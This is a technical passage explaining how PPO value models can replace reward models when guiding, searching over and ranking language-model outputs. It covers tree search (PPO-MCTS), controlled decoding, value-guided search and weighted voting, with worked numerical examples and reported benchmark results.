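$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}\, r(s_{T+1})$$

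The last term is the real reward, and the rest are the value model's own predictions for later states. Training a model on its own later predictions is called *bootstrapping*. With λ = 0.95, the weight on the real reward halves about every 14 tokens. At 100 tokens from the end, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so 99.4% of the target comes from the model's own predictions. In a 53-token summary, the reward still has a weight of about 0.07 in the first token's target.

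In principle, the reward can still reach early tokens. The value model learns to predict the score near the end of the answer, and those predictions become targets for slightly earlier states. This process must repeat many times to reach the start of an answer several thousand tokens long, and the policy changes in the meantime. If the predictions started out wrong, the targets for early tokens will repeat the errors for a long time.

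Yuan and colleagues' solution was to use λ = 1 for the value model and keep λ = 0.95 for the policy. Every state's target then includes the full reward, however far the state is from the end. Without this change, the *VAPO* recipe scored 33 instead of 60. NVIDIA's current library has an option to set the two λ values separately.

Reward decay has little effect near the end of an answer. At $s_T$, the weight on the real reward is 1 for any λ, so the last prediction before the end token always trains on the actual score. The states closest to a finished answer therefore have the most reliable targets, which is the best argument for trusting the extrapolation. A value model can distinguish good endings from bad ones even if it is poor at guiding the start of a long answer.

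### How much of the reward model survives

The same initial weights can thus help at the end token and hurt at every token before it. Liu and colleagues defend the weights at the end token, while Yuan and colleagues criticize them on prefixes, so both can be right at the start of training. It is harder to say what happens to the benefit at the end token as PPO removes the harm at earlier ones.

The value model's initial error seems to shrink quickly once it has proper targets. During value pretraining by Yuan and colleagues, the loss fell steeply, then much more slowly. They interpret the steep fall as the model finding the right range of values, and the slow one as the model learning which tokens help. The slow stage mattered to the final result. After equal amounts of policy training, AIME scores were 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. They suspect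 that the longest run overfitted.

Removing the error at prefixes will probably also change the output at the end token, because the positions share weights. In the summary above, the outputs were around −5 early on and 0.65 at the end. Training needs to raise the early outputs by more than 5. The easiest way is to increase the bias of the last layer, which adds the same constant at every position. That would also raise the finished summary's output from 0.65 to more than 5, and no loss term would lower it again. Alternatively, the network could stop responding to signs that a text is incomplete, which would correct the outputs at prefixes and leave the output at the end token nearly unchanged. Real training presumably does some of both.

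A constant shift is harmless in best-of-n, where every candidate is finished and gets the same bonus. It causes problems in tree search, which compares finished answers with unfinished ones. If all finished answers score 5 points higher than they should, the search will end its answers too early.

The length of training also matters. Liu and colleagues trained their chatbot for only 50 PPO steps, so its value model may have kept much of the reward model's behaviour at the end token. Huang and colleagues trained on a million sampled summaries. They describe the resulting value model as acting like a reward model at every token, but they base this on its predictions during the answer, which don't show that its output for a finished answer still matches the reward model's score.

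Developers can check this before they lose access to the scorer by comparing the two models' outputs on only a few thousand finished answers. If the value model is off by a constant or a factor, they can correct for it. Anyone who plans the substitution in advance can do better by adding the missing term, $(V(s_{T+1}) - r(s_{T+1}))^2$, to the value loss. The advantage calculation would still use zero for $V(s_{T+1})$, so the policy's training targets would stay the same.

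### Values and rewards on different scales

Even a value model that extrapolates perfectly predicts the reward used in training, which may differ from the scorer's raw output. NVIDIA's example configuration converts a checker's 0 and 1 into −1 and +1, so a prefix with a 60% chance of success has a value of 0.2. Huang and colleagues gave every summary without an end token a fixed reward of −1, regardless of the reward model's score, so their value model also had to predict whether the policy would finish in time.

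Normalising the terminal reward with fixed constants is easy to undo, but *whitening* is harder to undo. It rescales all the step rewards in a training batch so that their standard deviation is 1, and usually keeps their mean. Most step rewards in a long answer are close to zero, so the standard deviation is small and the scaling factor is large.

Suppose every answer in a batch has 100 tokens, there is no KL penalty, and half the answers earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The step rewards have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. Whitening multiplies each of them by about 14.2 and then subtracts about 0.066 to restore the mean. The subtraction applies to every token, including those with no reward. A prefix with a 50% chance of success therefore has a value of about 0.5 at the first token (14.2 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.066) and about 7.0 just before the last token.

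Suppose a search reaches a finished, correct answer and scores it with the original checker. The answer gets 1, so it ranks below the unfinished one at 7.0, which leads to a wrong answer half the time. If the value model scores both and extrapolates well, the finished answer gets about 14 and ranks higher. In this case the value model works better than the real reward, unless someone can reconstruct the scaling, which is difficult because the factor changes from batch to batch. Liu and colleagues report that value estimates in their search could be in the tens, and attribute this to such implementation choices.

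*The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023), a blog post, argues that neither trick is necessary because each one multiplies the returns by a factor and adds an offset. The value model can learn the offset, and developers can adjust other settings to absorb the factor. The post acknowledges that whitening's offset depends on how many tokens are left, but suggests the value model can learn to predict that too.

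The argument is convincing for answers of fixed length, but when the policy controls the length, a penalty of 0.066 per token gives it an incentive to stop early. A value model can't remove that incentive by predicting the average length. Huang and colleagues found that whitening made their models write shorter summaries. A value model from such a run predicts a mixture of quality and remaining length, so it is harder to use in place of a score of quality alone.

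One variation in the KL penalty that has a smaller effect is *clamping*, which replaces every negative log-ratio with zero, so a token that the policy has made less likely no longer adds to the reward. Hugging Face gives an example with log-ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 and a final score of 0.4. With β = 0.15, the return from the first token is about 0.36 without clamping and 0.30 with it. This gap of 0.06 comes from only three tokens, and it can become substantial over hundreds.

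An *adaptive* coefficient changes β during training to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model. OpenAI's 2019 code started β at 0.15 and could adjust it slightly after each batch. If the policy stays well beyond the chosen distance for 100 batches of 512 answers, β rises to about 0.42. A search that still uses 0.15 will then penalize each token roughly a third as much as the value model's later targets do.

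Neither whitening nor the adaptive coefficient directly changes the score of a finished answer, because no KL penalties remain. But they do affect how it compares with unfinished answers, whose values include the penalties still to come. For the sentiment and toxicity tasks, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by turning both off during training. They left both on for the chatbot, so the search had to use the value model's estimates without adding the KL penalties.

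## How does tree search work with the value model in place of the reward?

A policy that samples its answer one token at a time can't change a token once it has been sampled. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the task is to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" cheerfully. The policy's most likely next token is "bad", which leads to a gloomy sentence. Their tree search method, PPO-MCTS, tries out several continuations before choosing the next token, and it chooses "person", which leads to a cheerful sentence. PPO-MCTS uses the terminal reward at only one step, where the value model can replace it.

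### Monte Carlo tree search

The possible continuations of a prefix form a tree. The prefix is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each longer text is a node. Even 50 candidate tokens at each step give more than 6 million four-token continuations, so examining them all is impractical.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a small part of the tree by repeating a procedure called a simulation. Each simulation walks down from the root to an unexplored node, estimates how good the text there is, and adds that estimate to the average kept at every node it passed. Later simulations use these averages to choose which branches to follow. Promising branches therefore get more visits, but the search also visits some branches that look poor, in case an early estimate was wrong.

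The method comes from programs that play board games. These programs originally estimated a position with a *playout*, in which they played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one made by random sampling. With text, a playout would require finishing the answer and scoring it at every simulation. To save time, Liu and colleagues instead run the value model once on each new node.

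### One simulation in PPO-MCTS

The search stores a visit count $N(s)$ and a mean value $\bar V(s)$ for each node. For each branch it stores $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return from adding token $a$ to text $s$.

A simulation starts by *selecting* a path. At each node, it follows the token with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\; p_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

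where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$. This formula is called PUCT. Its second term is a bonus for tokens that the policy considers likely and the search has rarely tried, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the size of that bonus. The path ends at a node $s^*$ that the search hasn't explored yet.

The search then *expands* that node. The policy computes its next-token probabilities, and the $k$ most likely tokens become new branches.

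Next, the search *evaluates* the node, and this is the step that the substitution changes:

$$\bar V(s^*) \leftarrow \begin{cases} V(s^*) & \text{if the text is unfinished} \\ r(s_{T+1}) & \text{if it is finished and the scorer is available} \\ V(s_{T+1}) & \text{if it is finished and the scorer is missing} \end{cases}$$

Finally, the search *backs up* the estimate. Moving from $s^*$ towards the root, it updates each branch and node on the path:

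$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s'), \qquad \bar V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}, \qquad N(s) \leftarrow N(s) + 1$$

The mean value of a node is the average of its branches' values, weighted by visits. Once the search has visited a node's children, the average no longer includes the node's own first estimate.

The term $r(s,a)$ is PPO's step reward, which includes the terminal reward at the last token. The finished node's value already contains the terminal reward, so the backup should add only the KL penalty for that token.

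A finished text has no continuations, so the search never expands it. If a later simulation reaches the same text, it goes straight to the backup and adds another visit with the same score.

After $S$ simulations, the program chooses the next token from the visit counts at the root, with probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$. When the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, it almost always picks the most visited token, and a higher temperature adds variety. Visit counts are safer than $Q$ values because one overestimate can give a branch a high $Q$, but the branch gets many visits only if its estimates stay high. The program then appends the token and searches again from the longer text.

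In the standard algorithm, untried branches usually start with $Q = 0$. In PPO-MCTS, Liu and colleagues start them with the value of their parent, $V(s^*)$. The starting value matters because the value model's outputs can be in the tens. Suppose the first branch tried gets an estimate of 20, while the others start at 0. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 8$ and 50 visits to the parent, an untried token with probability 0.05 has a bonus of only about 2.8, so the search keeps returning to the first branch. If the untried branches also start near 20, the bonus can be enough for the search to try one of them.

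In their sentiment task, turning this change off lowered the share of positive texts from 87% to 79% and the share of distinct two-word sequences, a measure of diversity, from 0.79 to 0.36. Raising $c_{\text{puct}}$ to 32 restored most of the diversity but lowered the share of positive texts further, to 74%.

### A small tree, worked twice

Suppose the goal is a cheerful text and the answer so far is "The film was long". The policy gives "but" a probability of 0.6 and the end token 0.4, and we ignore all other tokens. The value model scores the current text 0.5 and "The film was long but" 0.6. After "but", the policy gives "gripping" a probability of 0.55 and "watchable" 0.45, and the value model scores the resulting texts 0.8 and 0.6. The true reward for stopping at "The film was long" is 0.3. There is no KL penalty, and $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$.

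In the first simulation, "but" has a PUCT score of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.10 and the end token has 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90, so the search tries "but". The table shows four simulations run twice, once with the true reward of 0.3 for the finished text and once with a value model that wrongly outputs 1.0 for it.

| Simulation | PUCT scores with true reward ("but", end) | Branch taken | PUCT scores with wrong value ("but", end) | Branch taken |
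|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10, 0.90 | but | 1.10, 0.90 | but |
| 2 | 1.02, 1.07 | end | 1.02, 1.07 | end |
| 3 | 1.12, 0.65 | but, gripping | 1.12, 1.35 | end |
| 4 | 1.20, 0.70 | but, watchable | 1.20, 1.27 | end |

With the true reward, "but" gets three of the four visits and the answer continues. With the wrong value, the end token gets three, so a program that picks the most visited token will stop at "The film was long", which scores 0.3. If the program samples from the visit counts instead, at a temperature of 2, it will stop there 63% of the time.

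More visits to the finished text can't correct this mistake, because the text has nothing below it to search and its first estimate never changes. When the search returns to an unfinished text, it looks further ahead and replaces the old estimate with newer ones.

The opposite error, valuing finished answers too low, makes the search continue too long. For example, if the value model had learned the textbook value of 0 for every finished answer, the search would tend to extend good answers that should have ended.

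### How Go programs score finished games

The Go programs that made value-guided search famous still used the equivalent of the terminal reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, judges unfinished games with a value network instead of playouts. When its search reaches the end of a game, it stops and takes the result from the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists this as one of three places where AlphaZero relies on knowing the rules.

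As a game nears its end, AlphaZero's search reaches more real results, which correct the network's errors. PPO-MCTS lacks this correction when the value model replaces the reward, because its search scores even finished texts with the value model's predictions.

MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, is a closer precedent. Its search isn't given the rules of the game, so it uses the network's value everywhere, including at finished games, and can even continue past the end of a game. Training prepares the network for this by treating a finished game as an *absorbing* state, one that no further move can change. The network therefore has training targets for positions after the end, whereas a PPO value model has none.

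The training seems to work, at least in a simple game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row. They had it predict values for up to 100 moves after the game ended, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 10 moves. In one search tree, White completed five in a row after Black had won, and the predicted value still favoured Black.

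Guei and colleagues also studied why MuZero plays well even though its predictions get worse as it looks further ahead. In Go, some predictions were too high and others too low, so averaging over several positions removed much of the error. In the Atari game Pong, the errors were mostly in one direction, so averaging didn't help. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search ran thousands of simulations per move.

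These results suggest that PPO-MCTS can tolerate a fair amount of random error on unfinished texts, since each branch averages over many of them. Averaging can't remove the error on a finished text, because every visit to it returns the same value. If the value model also scores all finished texts too high, errors on different endings won't cancel out either.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) built a similar search around the same time as Liu and colleagues, but avoided this problem. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, the value function guides the search only until an answer is finished. The finished answer then gets the true reward if one is available, and otherwise the output of an outcome reward model that they trained on the scores of finished answers.

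*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a later survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that tree search is most effective when a program can reliably check the finished answer, as with unit tests for code. The value model replaces the terminal reward when no program can reliably do this.

### Results in 2023

Liu and colleagues used the value model in place of the reward for sentiment and toxicity, where they treated the reward as the final objective, and for knowledge generation, where the reward required an answer key. The table compares PPO-MCTS with ordinary sampling from the same policy. Toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts, and lower is better.

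| Task | Measure | Sampling | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Share of texts with the desired sentiment | 52.44% | 86.72% |
| Negative sentiment | Share of texts with the desired sentiment | 65.28% | 91.09% |
| Toxicity | Average maximum toxicity | 0.1880 | 0.1241 |
| Knowledge | Accuracy of the question-answering model | 58.69% | 59.11% |

In knowledge generation, the search raised accuracy by only 0.42 percentage points over the policy alone, though the gain held on all five question sets. The question-answering model scored 55.07% without any generated knowledge. The policy's statements added 3.62 points to that, and the search's statements added 4.04. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 12% improvement in usefulness because 4.04 is about 12% more than 3.62.

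They also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of texts for sentiment and toxicity. Each cell below gives the share of pairs in which crowdworkers preferred the sampled text, followed by the share in which they preferred the text from the search.

| Raters' question | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which has more of the desired quality? | 27%, 49% | 29%, 47% | 19%, 27% |
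| Which is more fluent? | 37%, 50% | 44%, 34% | 43%, 43% |
| Which is more on topic? | 44%, 37% | 50%, 30% | 37%, 45% |

The raters agreed that the search produced more of the desired sentiment, so the gain wasn't just an artefact of the classifier. But they found the search's texts less on topic in both sentiment tasks, and less fluent when the desired sentiment was negative. Searching for a high sentiment score plausibly causes this, because the classifier doesn't measure whether a continuation follows from its prompt, and changing the subject can be the easiest way to make a gloomy text cheerful. The toxicity results show the opposite pattern, perhaps because a continuation can be polite without changing the subject.

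### Good at steering, poor at ranking

Liu and colleagues also tried other ways of using the same models to produce positive texts. The table includes perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model. They use it to measure fluency, and lower values are better.

| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 52.44% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the value model | 51.47% | 3.56 |
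| Best-of-n, chosen by the reward model | 72.16% | 3.58 |
| One-token look-ahead with the value model | 62.47% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model throughout | 81.00% | 3.80 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.72% | 3.42 |

Best-of-n is the most informative comparison for the substitution. Choosing among 50 finished texts with the value model worked no better than taking one at random, adding only 0.3 percentage points when the goal was negative sentiment. It did slightly better on toxicity, where choosing among 20 texts reduced the average maximum toxicity from 0.1880 to 0.1782.

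Best-of-n relies on the value model's untrained output for finished texts, while the search relies mostly on its trained outputs for unfinished ones. The simplest explanation for the results is that the value model guided generation well but was almost useless for ranking finished texts. If so, $V(s_{T+1})$ was a poor replacement for the reward in the sentiment task, even though the search that used it did very well.

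Another possible explanation is that the 50 candidates were so similar that no scorer could have found a better one. The reward model's 72% seems to rule this out, but 72% is itself surprisingly low. The same classifier chose the texts and graded them, so one positive candidate was enough for success. Two independent draws with a 52.44% chance of success would include a positive text 77% of the time. Either the policy produced almost only positive texts for some prompts and almost only negative ones for others, or this comparison used far fewer than 50 candidates. Liu and colleagues give n = 50 when describing the version that uses the value model. If the reward model chose from fewer candidates, its advantage at ranking was even larger than the table suggests.

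The value model also doesn't always steer generation well. One-token look-ahead takes the policy's 10 most likely tokens, uses the value model to score the text after each one, and samples a token according to those scores. It raised the share of positive texts by 10 points but made the text much less fluent. In the chatbot task, it lowered the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89. Its scores leave out the policy's probabilities, which PUCT uses, and it doesn't average over longer continuations.

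Some of the search's gain over sampling may not come from the value model. Liu and colleagues varied the number of simulations and branches together. With one of each, the search can only pick the policy's most likely token at each step, which is *greedy decoding*. This produced 64% positive texts, against 52% for sampling, though the 25 continuations of a prompt were nearly identical. The share rose to 79% with 10 of each, 83% with 20 and 87% with 50. Greedy decoding is therefore a stronger baseline than sampling if diversity doesn't matter, but the value model still seems to account for most of the gain.

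Using the reward model throughout the search also worked surprisingly well, producing 81% positive texts even though the model wasn't trained on prefixes. This version had an unfair advantage because the reward model was also the classifier that graded the results, but it still did worse than PPO-MCTS on both sentiment and fluency. In the chatbot task, searching with the reward model gave an average reward of 1.70, compared with 1.72 for ordinary decoding and 1.75 for PPO-MCTS.

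### No experiment isolates the substitution

None of these comparisons measures how much worse the search performs when the value model replaces the terminal reward. The version that uses the reward model throughout changes the scores of both unfinished and finished texts. Isolating the effect of the substitution would require running the same search twice, with the value model scoring unfinished texts both times, and changing only the scorer for finished ones. Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison for any task.

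They also don't report how often the search reached an end token. This probably happened rarely in the sentiment and toxicity tasks, where the model added at most 20 tokens and was unlikely to end a document so soon. The end token enters the tree only if it is among the policy's 50 most likely next tokens in the sentiment task, or the 20 most likely in the toxicity task, and the search must then visit that branch to reach it.

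Liu and colleagues define a terminal node as one that follows an end token, so a text that reaches the 20-token limit without an end token is still unfinished. The search would use $V$ for such a text even if the reward model were available. Replacing the reward with $V$ therefore changes nothing in a search tree that contains no end tokens.

However, the limit can cause a related problem. When the program chooses the 20th token, every text it evaluates already has at least 20 new tokens. If PPO training used the same limit, the value model had no training targets for any of these texts. This might harm the choice of the last few tokens, but by then the earlier ones have usually determined the sentiment.

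The substitution probably mattered more in the knowledge task, where the model writes short statements and usually finishes them. That task also had the smallest gain, but this can't be attributed to the substitution, because the search ran only 10 simulations per token and better statements can improve a question-answering model only to a limited extent.

The chatbot results don't settle the question either, because it isn't clear which scorer was used on the finished answers. The basic command in the software Liu and colleagues released takes only a policy and a value model, so anyone who follows its instructions will score finished texts with the value model by default.

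### Searching without the KL penalty

When the reference model is missing or whitening has changed the scale of the rewards, PPO-MCTS uses a second approximation, which replaces $Q(s,a)$ with $\bar V(s')$. This drops the penalty for the token just added. Liu and colleagues used this approximation only for the chatbot.

Suppose one token leads to a text with a mean value of 0.8, but the policy makes that token ten times as likely as the reference model does. With β = 0.15, its penalty is 0.15 × ln 10, or about 0.35, so its $Q$ in the exact search is about 0.45. Another token that leads to a value of 0.7 with no penalty therefore has the higher $Q$ in the exact search, but the approximate search reverses this order. Liu and colleagues warn that the approximation increases the risk of reward hacking.

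The approximation removes the penalties for tokens inside the search tree, but the value model's estimates still include the predicted penalties for tokens after it.

The PUCT formula also keeps the search close to the policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) cites a result that, with this kind of bonus, the visit counts at the root approximate the solution to a regularised optimisation problem, which trades a higher value against staying near the policy. The pull towards the policy weakens with more simulations. If visits are proportional to the policy's probabilities, the bonus for each token is about $c_{\text{puct}}/\sqrt{N(s)}$, so four times as many simulations halve it. The pull is towards the trained policy, not the reference model, so it can't undo any drift that happened during PPO.

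Using both approximations is riskier than either alone, because the search then has no real reward for finished answers and no explicit penalty for the unusual tokens that led to them.

### The cost of searching

Each simulation runs the policy once and the value model once. If the two networks are the same size, Liu and colleagues estimate that a search with $S$ simulations takes about $2S$ times as long as ordinary sampling, which is 100 times as long for sentiment, 40 times for toxicity and 20 times for knowledge. Keeping the part of the tree below the chosen token saves some work. When the number of simulations equals the number of branches, this is guaranteed to save only one node, but Liu and colleagues say it usually saves many more.

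Sharing one network between the policy and the value model helps more, because the value head can reuse computations the policy has already done. In a test by Feng and colleagues, evaluating up to 50 possible next tokens took 2.02 seconds with a separate value network and no stored computations, and 0.074 seconds with a shared network and stored computations.

Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how well other methods do with the same computation. Feng and colleagues compared methods using roughly equal amounts of computation. On grade-school mathematics problems, their value-guided search solved 51.9% while generating 561 tokens per problem. Sampling several solutions and weighting their votes with an outcome reward model solved 52.3% with 500 tokens, so the search had no advantage.

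The search did much better when it planned up to 64 individual tokens to get a high score from a preference model. It reached an average reward of 2.22 with 186 runs of the network per prompt, while the best of several samples averaged 1.52 with 580 runs. A version of MCTS that updated its averages only after reaching a finished answer averaged 0.16 with 592 runs. These results support using a value model to score unfinished texts, but in these experiments a model trained on final scores scored the finished ones.

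More training is another alternative to search. Liu and colleagues trained the positive-sentiment policy for ten times as many steps in total, and ordinary sampling from it gave 86.34% positive texts, almost the same as PPO-MCTS with the original policy. The text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 4.12 against 3.42. Extra training is done only once, while search adds computation to every token, so training may use less compute overall for a heavily used model. Search can also be combined with more training. Adding it to a policy with five times the original training produced 96% positive texts, and doubling that training brought no further gain.

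## Which value models are trained to guide and choose answers without a reward model?

PPO gives its value model no training target for a finished answer. Anyone who still has the scorer during training can fix this by sampling complete answers from a fixed policy, scoring each one once, and training a value model to predict that score from every position in the answer, including the last. The value model can then guide generation and score finished answers without further calls to the scorer.

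### Giving the last position a target

In the simplest version, the loss for one answer of T tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \big(V(s_t) - r(s_{T+1})\big)^2$$

PPO's critic minimises a similar sum, but that sum stops at $s_T$, and its target is the return $G_t$, which includes KL penalties. For the answer "Yes." to the question of whether 7 is prime, with a reward of 1, the two sets of targets are:

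| Answer so far | PPO critic's target | Target in the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.92 | 1 |
| Yes. | 0.97 | 1 |
| Yes. (ended) | none | 1 |

For a given text, the output that minimises the squared error is the average score of the answers that begin with it. A target of 1 for the bare prompt therefore doesn't make the model overconfident, because other sampled answers to the same prompt will earn 0 and bring the average down. A finished answer has only one possible score, so the best output there is the terminal reward itself. The policy stays fixed, unlike in PPO.

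*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this design, from 2023, and calls the value model a *prefix scorer*. The paper's definition of value includes the reward for the token just written, while the textbook definition counts only later rewards, so the value of a finished answer equals its score instead of 0.

For rewards of 0 or 1, later designs replace the squared error with the cross-entropy loss, $-r \log V - (1-r)\log(1-V)$, at each position. The value of $V$ that minimizes the expected loss is also the average reward.

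### Learning from outcomes or from predictions

Mudgal and colleagues tried two targets for unfinished text. The *Monte Carlo* target, which they took from an earlier method called FUDGE, is the final score of the sampled answer, as in the loss above. It is correct on average but noisy, because a good prefix can lead to a bad ending by chance.

Their other target uses bootstrapping:

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = \begin{cases} \sum_a p_{\theta_0}(a \mid s_t)\, V(s_t, a) & \text{if the text is unfinished} \\ r(s_{T+1}) & \text{if it is finished} \end{cases}$$

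Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the frozen base model, and $V(s_t, a)$ is the value after adding token $a$. Suppose the text is "The film was long", and the base model continues with "but" 60% of the time and stops 40% of the time. If the value after "but" is 0.6 and the finished text scores 0.3, the target is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. The answers in the training data can come from any source, since the target averages over the base model's next tokens. But training has to run the base model to get its next-token probabilities.

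Both losses train the last position on the real score, but when the reward was the length of a response, the Monte Carlo version's predictions for finished responses were much noisier than the other's. The noisy targets at earlier positions probably affected the last one too, because all positions share the same weights.

### Steering by tokens or by blocks

The most direct way to steer is to reweight each next token by its value:

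$$p(a \mid s_t) \propto p_{\theta_0}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{\eta V(s_t, a)}$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets the strength of the guidance. In the film example, setting $\eta = 2$ raises the probability of "but" from 60% to 73%. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best tradeoff between increasing the value and staying close to the base model when guidance applies only to the next token and the base model generates the rest.

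Their other method samples K candidates for the next block of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the chosen block ends the answer. Near the end, it compares blocks that finish the answer with blocks that don't, so it depends on the value model having been trained at the answer's last position.

They tested both methods with a small PaLM 2 model from Google. When the reward was length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time with the bootstrapped value model gave about the same results as best-of-50 with the true reward. But length is unusually easy to predict. When the reward model scored helpfulness and harmlessness, steering by blocks clearly beat steering by tokens but didn't match best-of-n with the reward model itself. Longer blocks generally gave better results, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tried.

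Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use blocks of 4,096 tokens because their policies write long chains of reasoning. For each mathematics problem, they collected 14 solutions from four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model finish it from each point. A checker labelled the 56 completions as correct, incorrect or incomplete (cut off at the limit of 16,384 tokens). They then removed the problems that the smallest model never solved, which left about 2.5 million labelled completions for 45,000 problems.

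Their value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the final label from every position in a completion, and its value is the probability it gives to "correct". The larger models supply varied beginnings, but the same small model writes every ending, so the value estimates the chance that this small model will finish the solution correctly. Labeling each completion once also takes much less work than labeling every step, as process reward models require, since a single DeepSeek solution can contain hundreds of line breaks.

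With a budget of N samples, the search keeps N/2 partial solutions, extends each with two new blocks, and keeps the half of the results with the highest values. A solution therefore goes through at most four rounds. In one problem, the task was to find the probability that a lottery player with at least two matching numbers has all four. The search rejected a solution valued at 0.009, which omitted the case of exactly three matches, and kept a correct one valued at 0.996.

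Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens and found that accuracy fell when blocks were much shorter than 4,096 tokens. They suggest that an imperfect value model does more damage when the search uses it at every token, because its errors can compound. Long blocks are also easier for the value model to compare, since two 4,096-token continuations usually differ more than two single tokens do.

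Accuracy was lower when the same search picked blocks at random and used the value model only for the final choice, which suggests that steering itself helped. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding solutions that never end. Up to half of the 1.5B policy's ordinary solutions reached the token limit, and the search cut the average length from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens.

### Ranking finished answers

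Ranking uses only the value model's scores for finished answers, and training the model on a target at the last position doesn't guarantee that those scores are good. Mudgal and colleagues tested their value models on pairs of finished responses that people had compared. The value models agreed with people on 63% of the pairs, while the reward model that had supplied their training scores agreed on 71%. Guessing gives 50%, so the value models had less than two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. It may also arise because the value models were trained on responses to Reddit conversations, while the test pairs came from the dataset used to train the reward model.

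A value model that never had such a target can still rank answers to some extent. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with PPO and used its critic to choose among finished mathematics solutions. Averaging the critic's values over each whole solution ranked the solutions better than using only the value at the last token. This fits the idea that the last output is unreliable, although averaging would also reduce ordinary noise.

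Sareen and colleagues' own method, RL^V, ranked solutions better than the critic did. It adds a verifier to training algorithms that have no value model, such as GRPO. These algorithms already produce many solutions with a correctness label, and normally use the labels only to improve the policy. RL^V also shows the policy each finished solution with the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." and trains it to give the right answer. The combined objective is

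$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}} + c\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}$$

where $c$ sets how much verification counts. After training, the score of a solution is the probability that the model gives to "Yes".

With 512 samples per problem, RL^V was 4% more accurate on MATH500, a set of competition problems, than a policy trained with the same reinforcement learning but not as a verifier. It matched that policy's accuracy with up to 32 times fewer samples. On graduate-level physics questions, which weren't in its training data, the gain was more than 10%. When Sareen and colleagues added a separate output layer for the score, as in value models, the model became worse at both solving and verifying.

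Sharing one network can make the model worse at solving problems. With GRPO, raising $c$ increased the verifier's accuracy from about 50% (chance on the balanced test) to about 80%, but reduced the share of problems the model solved in one attempt from about 54% to 35%. With a leave-one-out algorithm, the share solved peaked when $c$ was around 1, so the trade-off depends on the training method. RL^V also trains the verifier only on finished solutions, so its scores for prefixes may not be useful.

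In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) train one value model both to guide the writing of computer programs and to choose among the finished ones. They run a tree search that builds programs line by line, and they score each finished program by the share of its tests that it passes. They then train the value model to predict these scores for finished programs and the search's average scores for unfinished ones. When the language model later writes new programs, the value model guides another tree search and selects the final program without running any tests.

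With Qwen3-8B as the policy and 100 samples per problem, the average score on six coding benchmarks rose from 0.503 with ordinary sampling to 0.615 with the value model. An outcome reward model reached 0.531 with best-of-n and 0.538 with tree search. However, the outcome reward model was trained on curated public data, while the value model was trained on search data collected for the purpose. Part of the difference may therefore come from better-matched data rather than from training on unfinished programs.

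### Weighting votes

When answers are short enough to compare, there is another way to use the values of finished answers. A plain majority vote counts how many solutions reach each answer, and a *weighted vote* adds up their values instead. The three methods can choose three different answers from the same six solutions:

| Final answer | Values of the solutions | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-n |
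|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | **3** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | **1.3** | 0.7 |
| 75 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

A single overrated solution can make a wrong answer win best-of-n, whereas a wrong answer usually needs several solutions that reach it to win a weighted vote. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the weighted vote beat best-of-n at every budget. Their search improved on plain sampling when it ended with a weighted vote, but not when it ended with best-of-n. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, on four recent high-school mathematics competitions.

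| Method | 1.5B policy, 256 samples | 7B policy, 128 samples | 14B policy, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 19.4 | 38.2 | 49.8 |
| Plain vote | 39.7 | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| Weighted vote | 43.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Search, then weighted vote | 45.7 | 56.4 | 61.0 |

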